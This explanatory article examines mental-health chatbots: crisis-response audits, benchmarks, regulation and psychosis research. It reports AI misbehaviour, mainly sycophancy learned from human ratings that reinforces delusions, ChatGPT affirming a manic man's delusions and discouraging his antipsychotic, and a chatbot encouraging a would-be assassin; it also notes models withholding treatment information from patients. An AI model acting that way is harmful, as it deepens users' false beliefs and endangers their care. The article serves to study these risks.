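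Stamatis and her colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, which is more than most developers have published. An automated judge flagged 800 as possible cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed those that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed and confirmed 80 as real. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources.

The paper reports the three failures as 0.38 percent of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of those conversations involved no risk. Three failures in the 80 confirmed cases is nearly 4 percent, a fairer measure of how often the chatbot failed when the first safeguard had missed the danger. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six real cases, all of which had received crisis resources. That is reassuring, though six cases are very few. The audit also counts giving a hotline number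 as a success, whether or not the user called it.

Ash may well be safer than the general-purpose models its makers tested, even if tuning did little for the models that Kalinich and Torous tested. Ash is one product with its own data, and its makers tested the general-purpose models without the special instructions that a company could give them for mental health use.

Recent general-purpose models do well with or without such instructions. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) ranked 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated conversations involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, drug use or no risk. Two of its authors list an affiliation with the company Kivira Health. The combined risk scores ran from 52 to 96 out of 100, and the leading models scored above 95. Telling a model to act as a therapist mostly helped the weaker ones.

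The weaker models had the most trouble asking the questions a clinician would ask to find out how much danger someone was in. The average score on this part of the test was 80 and the lowest was 22, while the average for clinical judgement was nearly 100.

Another model, GPT-4o, played the patients in K-Bench. The team checked how realistic these patients were by comparing them with real users, but only in conversations without any risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. Nobody has therefore checked how closely the simulated crises resemble real ones. The simulated conversations also stop at 20 turns, and the risk categories don't include psychosis.

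### How agreement strengthens a false belief

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. The main worry about chatbots and delusions is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong or at risk.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain how training can teach a chatbot to agree with its users. A model first learns to predict text. The company then has people rate its replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. People tend to prefer information that fits what they already believe, and they enjoy hearing that they are right, so agreeable replies get good ratings and the model learns to agree. The company may only have wanted a helpful chatbot, but it measured helpfulness by people's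 approval, which is a poor measure when someone needs to hear that they are mistaken.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are spying on him, and asks a chatbot whether a meeting behind closed doors was about him. The chatbot replies that his suspicion is understandable given what he has noticed. He feels more certain and comes back with more evidence, which he now describes as part of a plot. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including his suspicions and its own earlier agreement, so it is likely to keep agreeing. A friend would eventually object or get tired of the conversation. After thousands of messages, the man may believe that a knowledgeable observer has confirmed his theory, when the chatbot has mostly rephrased his own ideas.

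Dohnány and his colleagues simulated such conversations with one copy of GPT-4o-mini as the user and another as the chatbot. In 300 ten-turn simulations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The loop can therefore occur between two language models instructed to have particular personalities, but the simulations do not show how a person would respond.

Real conversations provide better evidence. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises an analysis of chat logs from 19 users who had delusional conversations with chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Over 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and over 45 percent of all messages contained delusional material. Users tended to continue conversations in which the chatbot endorsed their delusions. But it is hard to tell from logs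 like these whether the chatbot's agreement strengthened people's beliefs or whether people with stronger beliefs drew more agreement.

Torous gives a similar account of the danger in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*. He lists very long conversations, the belief that a chatbot is sentient, and perhaps talking to it by voice as risk factors that often appear in public reports of harm. He adds that having them does not mean a person will come to harm.

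### Four roles in psychosis

Torous objects to the phrase "AI psychosis", a media label and not a diagnosis, because people apply it to any case involving a chatbot. He proposed a more precise vocabulary in The Lancet Digital Health with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist in his division, and Spencer Roux, a member of Harvard's Digital Patient Advisory Board. They distinguish four roles a chatbot can play.

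A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it triggers psychosis in someone who has never had it. Augustin and colleagues list one clinical case, published as new-onset psychosis associated with AI. The patient relapsed after she stopped taking antipsychotics and went back to the chatbot. The relapse fits the idea that the chatbot was to blame, but stopping the medication could also explain it.

A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it worsens an illness that someone already has. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. The patient then starts sleeping less and withdrawing from other people.

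A chatbot is a co-author when it helps develop a story that leads the user towards dangerous acts. In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his plan and encouraged him when he said he was an assassin.

Finally, a chatbot can be the object of a delusion. Someone developing schizophrenia might decide a chatbot has supernatural powers, much as earlier patients believed the television was speaking to them. Torous thinks taking the chatbot away from that person would probably not stop the illness.

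*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the categories overlap. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain was perfect and had a special link with AI. ChatGPT told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." It suggested ways to promote his revelations and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital prescribed. He refused the drug and cited a chatbot's advice as one reason.

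ChatGPT was a co-author here, since it helped him act on his delusions, and AI was the object of at least one of them. The other two roles don't fit well, because he had no earlier illness for the chatbot to amplify, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely cause than ChatGPT.

The typology mixes two kinds of label. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" describe the chatbot's effect on the illness, while "co-author" and "object" describe what happened in the conversation. A clinician could reasonably choose one label from each pair, and would need another label for a patient whose first episode has some other cause but gets worse with chatbot use.

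Torous would like clinicians to ask, "Is the AI the catalyst here, or is it not?" In this man's case, it probably was not. But the advice to refuse treatment was dangerous regardless of what had caused his illness, and a clinician would need to know about it.

### How rare is the catalyst?

Torous treats psychosis, and when he read about AI psychosis in the news he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that he was comfortable calling it "very rare" for AI to be a catalyst, and that his field generally agrees that patients are not arriving at hospital saying AI caused their illness.

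That is reasonable evidence against a large increase in psychosis, because emergency departments would probably notice a sharp rise whatever its cause. It is weaker evidence against a small increase. Someone who is delusional is unlikely to say that a chatbot caused the delusion, since they think the belief is true. If nobody asks about chatbots, the case will look like any other first episode of psychosis. Shah and Morrin urge clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use.

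Some clinicians do report seeing such patients. Two of Dohnány's co-authors have met people in British clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to involve this kind of loop, and Morrin and his colleagues write that many clinicians are seeing a worrying pattern. These reports don't contradict Torous, who accepts that chatbots more often amplify delusions, help write them or become their object. But they suggest that one clinic's cases are a poor guide to what happens elsewhere.

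Surveys can reach people who never come to a clinic. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those whose answers suggested a raised risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have used AI, but were more likely to use it heavily and to see it as a friend, therapist or partner. Between 13 and 31 percent of this higher-risk group reported each of several delusion-related experiences with AI. The screening questionnaire cannot diagnose psychosis, though, and it put 28 percent of the sample in the higher-risk group. The study also surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show whether chatbots increased the risk or people at risk were drawn to chatbots.

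OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users, about half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure has the same problem as the one for suicide, because many of these people would have been ill anyway.

Torous is probably right that chatbots rarely cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, but nobody has measured how rarely. Even a rare effect could harm many people when a product is this popular. If ChatGPT triggered psychosis in one of every 100,000 of its 800 million weekly users, that would be 8,000 people, and a psychiatrist in Boston, like Torous, might never meet any of them.

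### Dependence, and how little anyone has measured

In August 2026 Diel, Torous and an international team published a scoping review of research on these harms. They found 119 articles, and the largest group, 36, concerned dependence on chatbots, such as craving them, withdrawing from other people or struggling to stop using them.

Dependence on a chatbot can be painful. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users likened the loss to the death of a loved one. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence. However, researchers often adapted their questionnaires from ones about smartphones or social media, and nobody has checked the results against a clinical diagnosis. Attachment to a chatbot may also benefit some people.

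It is also unclear whether dependence on chatbots harms mental health or poor mental health leads to dependence. Lonely, anxious and depressed people are more likely to become dependent, but 19 of the 36 studies measured mental health and dependence at only one point in time. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the kind of use researchers assigned made no significant difference to outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, perhaps because they were already struggling.

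There is much less research on psychosis. Only seven of the 119 articles concerned AI psychosis, and six of those offered theories but no new data. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional ideas and found that they were more likely to reinforce delusions when the user expressed them subtly. None of the seven was a clinical case report, so the count misses some of the evidence from patients.

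Diel and his colleagues looked only for harms, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also found almost no research on how often failures such as sycophancy occur in real conversations about mental health, and none on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms.

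## The testing, regulation and clinical oversight Torous wants

Torous thinks Congress can make chatbots safer even though much about their harms is still unknown. He argued this before the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 18 November 2025.

Torous starts his argument by noting that millions of people use chatbots for mental health, although nobody built those chatbots for that purpose. He said that making these products safer is difficult and expensive, and that companies have little incentive to pay for it unless Congress requires them to. In an interview a month later, he told Clegg (2025), in *Feasible but Fragile*, that mental health apps had competed on clicks and engagement in "a race to the bottom" that made them neither safer nor more effective.

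Torous thinks public standards would let companies compete on safety, and that without them the company with the biggest marketing budget will win. This is plausible, because users can't easily judge safety. Someone can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is pleasant to talk to, but not how it would reply if she became suicidal. A company that improves those replies will win few customers by doing so unless somebody tests the products and publishes the results.

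Companies have other reasons to care about safety, including lawsuits and bad publicity. In April 2026 Google announced better crisis support in Gemini and $30 million for crisis hotlines, according to Eck. But outsiders can't easily tell how well such improvements work. They can test a chatbot with their own messages, but they can't see its conversations with a real user over several months. Torous told the subcommittee that studying chatbots without company data is like "looking at shadows and patterns of shadows".

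Torous wants Congress to help companies share data securely with regulators and researchers. He told Spichak, in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?*, that much of the best data for now comes from papers the companies publish without peer review. "Yes, they could be lying, but what else can you do?" he said. Sharing the data raises privacy concerns, since few records are more sensitive than these conversations. But keeping researchers out does not keep the conversations private. Spichak also cites a 2026 preprint that found 17 of 20 LLMs sharing raw conversation data with third parties.

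### What he asks of the FDA, FTC and NIH

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Torous wants it to clarify which chatbots need clearance before they go on sale, how it will monitor them afterwards, and what evidence it will accept. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has already acted against mental health apps over privacy. He wants it to take similar action on AI, partly because of concerns that some companies train new models on patient data without explicit consent.

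He asks the National Institutes of Health (NIH), especially its mental health institute, for fast, neutral, high-quality research. He told Clegg that the first study should be large and open. Researchers also need to find out how people use chatbots and how often harm occurs.

Regulators will have trouble enforcing any of this until the field agrees on what counts as harm. Psychiatrists generally consider a four-point fall on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, a clinically significant improvement, but they have no similar convention for harm. Torous told Eck that everyone agrees suicide is the worst outcome, but that nobody has clearly defined the lesser degrees of harm.

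Companies can do most of what Torous wants, such as sharing data, advertising honestly and reporting problems, while their chatbots are on the market. These measures therefore avoid a common objection to regulation, which is that delay hurts people who have no other care. Wilhelm, for one, sees downsides to ignoring what AI offers while so many people struggle to get treatment.

Requiring clearance before sale, however, would keep some products from patients for months or years. Patients who would use ChatGPT in the meantime would lose any extra benefit a purpose-built chatbot would have given them, and nobody has yet shown how large that benefit is.

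### The wellness loophole

Companies can avoid FDA review by selling a chatbot as a wellness product. Torous told Congress that some choose their words carefully, promising to help with stress but not anxiety, or mood but not depression. They suggest a treatment on their websites but state in their terms and conditions that they provide no medical or psychiatric services. One patient showed him a disclaimer in which she had to promise to ignore any medical advice from the chatbot. Another company advertised a "clinical-grade" AI that it said fell outside the FDA's scope.

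Torous and Cipriani add that as of August 2025 no chatbot's maker would accept medical or legal responsibility for treating people with mental illness. They cite the terms of use for Ash, which bar people in crisis from using the service. Ash's makers have published tests of how well it responds to people in crisis.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products, which promote a healthy lifestyle and do not claim to diagnose or treat a disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" among the FDA's examples. Torous worries that the update makes it easier for companies to rebrand their products and avoid responsibility for what goes wrong.

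Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) says the formal definition stayed the same but more products may now qualify, particularly wearables and other sensors. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) says the FDA allowed some flexibility but did not rewrite its policy. National Law Review (2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment first.

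Torous described the "stress, not anxiety" wording to Congress seven weeks before the update, so the loophole predates it. The update may matter more for his own plans to combine chatbots with sensor data, because the FDA loosened its policy most for sensors.

Closing the loophole would also leave out the chatbots most people use, which are the ones Torous begins his argument with. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, so a rule that applies only to products with medical claims would not cover it. The rule would also add to the costs of companies that openly offer treatment. This is a bigger problem if Torous is right that general-purpose models may become the safest, because regulators would then demand the most evidence from products that people might not need.

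Torous and Cipriani report that the maker of Woebot, a rule-based chatbot, gave regulatory challenges as a key reason for closing it in summer 2025. That could mean that the evidence regulators wanted cost too much, or that nobody could tell what they wanted. The clear rules Torous calls for would help with the second problem, but stricter standards could raise the cost of evidence.

Torous told Spichak that companies with purpose-built chatbots should test them against the newer general models, because those models are quickly getting safer, and "do a better job of justifying themselves". Jacobson says he has internal data showing that Therabot is superior, but he refuses to run such a comparison because he considers the general models too unsafe to give to participants. His worry is reasonable for patients at high risk, but people already use the general models without supervision, and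 a trial could at least monitor its participants.

### What the states have done

Without a federal law, states have written their own. Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review with Torous as last author, searched for bills introduced in all 50 states between January 2022 and May 2025. They found 793 and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant bills, kept 143 that could affect AI in mental health. Only 28 of these mentioned mental health explicitly. Eleven states had enacted 20 of the 143, but only Utah and New York had enacted any of the 28.

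Few of the bills addressed the dangers that worry Torous most. Eight required plans for responding to suicidal users or threats, and none explicitly considered people with severe mental illness. Shumate and colleagues also found the wellness problem at state level, since a company may escape a law about therapy by calling its product a companion. Other bills put too much responsibility on clinicians. One in North Carolina would have made clinicians liable for harm and given developers immunity, although no clinician can foresee what an automatic software update will do. Shumate and colleagues would instead divide the duties among developers, the companies that deploy the tools, clinicians and licensing boards.

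Several laws have taken effect since their search ended. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, compares four states.

| State | Whom the law regulates | Main requirements | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Clinicians, except physicians | No AI in clinical decisions; written consent for other uses | $10,000 per violation |
| Utah | Companies behind mental health chatbots | Tell users it is AI; no sale of identifiable health data; limits on advertising | $2,500 per violation |
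| Nevada | AI companies, clinicians and schools | No AI products that deliver mental health care | $15,000 per violation |
| New York | Companies that run AI companions | Remind users it is AI; refer suicidal users to care | $15,000 per day |

A company could legally sell the same therapy chatbot in Utah but not in Nevada. In Illinois, a psychologist and a psychiatrist could use the same AI tool with the same patient, and only the psychologist would risk a penalty. Illinois also makes no exception for tools the FDA has approved, so a company would gain nothing there by going through the review Torous wants. New York's law comes closest to covering general-purpose products, because companies often market AI companions for everyday use.

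In December 2025 an executive order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of federal priorities. Colorado is already replacing its first AI law with a weaker one. Aldhalimi fears that other states will become reluctant to regulate, and points out that the order sets no national safety requirements. She wants a federal minimum that states could add to. Torous also complained to Congress about the patchwork of state laws, but striking them down without replacing them would leave less regulation than there was when he testified.

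### What clinicians would do

Torous wants people to use chatbots with human guides, and wants chatbots to help clinicians rather than replace them. He told Eck that some people clearly should not use chatbots, just as patients at high risk for schizophrenia should not use cannabis. A clinician can only give that advice after learning that the patient uses a chatbot.

Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, told Spichak that therapists should talk openly with clients about their AI use and could help them write better prompts, for example when a client wants coaching towards a particular goal. Jacobson worries that a general-purpose chatbot's advice may conflict with the therapist's, which is another reason to ask clients about their use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gives clinicians a structure for this conversation,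 covering how and why the patient uses AI, attachment to it, contact with reality and other risks, and the effect on daily life.

Torous's group also runs a digital literacy programme for patients. In 2026 he and Marlon Danilewitz published an article on the promise and perils of LLMs for therapy in Annals of Internal Medicine, a journal for physicians outside psychiatry. But guidance from clinicians can't reach people who don't have a clinician, and those people have the strongest reason to use a chatbot.

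Torous wants a stricter route to approval for chatbots that deliver therapy themselves. He and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind explored one in *A Framework for Clinical Validation of AI Therapeutic Agents*, which he told Congress would appear in the journal World Psychiatry. Google makes Gemini, so its researchers know the technology well but also have an interest in what regulators demand. Torous takes clinical validation to mean studying how real people use a product. That takes time, and his group has argued that clinicians need practical ways to evaluate chatbots without waiting for ideal methods.

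### How MindBench.ai works

MindBench.ai is the group's main attempt at this. Researchers had already published at least 60 frameworks for evaluating or regulating AI, but Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mindbench.ai* that none of them lets a patient or clinician determine which chatbot to use today. Their public website gives four kinds of information about each model or product.

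A technical profile covers practical matters such as privacy and whether the company stores conversations. The team kept 48 questions from its older database of mental health apps and added 59 about LLMs. Almost all the answers are a number or a yes or no, so that users can compare products side by side. A second profile uses personality tests to describe the chatbot's conversational style. Some, such as the Big Five, have good scientific support, but the Myers-Briggs and Enneagram have much less.

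The site also ranks models on benchmarks. One comes from a test for crisis counsellors, in which a client admits to thoughts too terrible to tell anybody. Experts gave an average rating of −2.14 to a reply assuring the client that the counsellor is a trained professional and will be objective, and +2.14 to a reply suggesting that the client expects other people to be shocked. Each model rates both replies, and the site compares its ratings with the experts'. This method captures degrees of quality and shows where experts disagree, but a model that recognises a good reply may not write one when a user needs it.

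Finally, the site has models explain their ratings step by step, because a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason may fail on the next case. In one case, a young man with a history of depression is sleeping little, talking fast and full of energy. A weak model might rate a sleeping pill as appropriate, while a better one would suggest asking about a family history of bipolar disorder. This check can miss bad reasoning, though, because a model's written explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

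The site has a separate ranking for each skill and no overall winner. Dwyer and colleagues admit that benchmarks like theirs are only a start, and that the field ultimately needs evidence on how months of use affect people's well-being.

### Scores on 610 conversations

Two studies from 2026 show what this kind of testing can find. AI companies often cite HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 simulated health conversations, as evidence of their models' medical ability, but the overall score does not show how a model does on mental health. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM screen the conversations and three clinicians review its choices, which left 610 about mental health. Twenty models answered these, and three of them graded all the answers against the criteria physicians had written for HealthBench. After adjusting for each grader's strictness, the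 team found no clear sign that the graders favoured their own answers.

Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with about 61 to 63 percent of the available points. In three families, the newest model scored below its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.1 percent to Claude Opus 5's 62.0, and Kimi K3 scored 56.8 to Kimi K2.6's 62.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.4 points below GPT-5.5, and since both are in the tied group, the difference may not be meaningful.

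These results count against Torous's hope that general-purpose models will become the safest, but they don't refute it. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 17.6 percent, so models have improved a lot even if scores fell with the latest releases. The benchmark measures the general quality of answers, and only 19 of its 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm. *MindEval* (2025), which tests models in longer simulated therapy conversations, also found that larger models and those with better reasoning did not necessarily do better.

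Torous's group had criticised HealthBench in the MindBench.ai paper, partly because few mental health experts had scored its cases. Choosing the relevant conversations does not fix that, since the grading criteria stayed the same. Flathers and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is safe or effective for everyday support, crises or clinical use.

### What 41 models recommend, and to whom

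In the second study, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 19 cases, in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient. They followed each version with five questions: an open request for recommendations, and one each about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. Forty-one models answered every question three times, giving 35,055 answers. Experts often disagree about treatment, so instead of marking the answers right or wrong, the team asked 29 of the models to rate long lists of treatments for the same cases and checked whether they recommended what they rated highly.

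Only 8 of the 239 options that models commonly recommended in answer to the open question had an average rating below zero. When the question was about one kind of treatment, 136 of 777 options did, and more than half of those were procedures. Models usually attached conditions to their weaker suggestions. For example, of 293 answers that mentioned certain antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 291 presented them as an addition to other treatment or as an option for patients who had only partly improved.

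The models were also fairly restrained with two people who probably needed no treatment. They made an average of 1.6 recommendations to someone under ordinary stress and 5.0 to someone recently widowed, compared with 11.8 across all cases. But when the stressed person asked about apps, 84 percent of answers recommended Headspace. The team worries that companies will learn to influence such recommendations, as they already do with search engines.

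The models gave clinicians answers much like a colleague's and gave patients and caregivers more cautious ones. They advised seeing a professional in 95 percent of answers to patients and caregivers and 66 percent of those to clinicians. They also gave patients and caregivers less unprompted information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, the models recommended it to clinicians 92 percent of the time, to caregivers 36 percent and to patients 18 percent.

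Part of this gap may come from the wording, because the clinician always named the diagnosis and the patient usually didn't. But when patients asked directly about medication, models recommended the drug 79 percent of the time. The models could usually identify the drug as relevant but did not mention it unprompted. Flathers and colleagues do not say whether they should have. The researchers sent each question to the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety filters of a consumer product, so ordinary users may get different answers.

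This drug carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and the models rated it below zero for all three. But loss of control over eating also occurs outside binge-eating disorder, and a real patient may mention little else. The models worked from textbook cases, so the study can't show whether they would tell these conditions apart before suggesting a stimulant.
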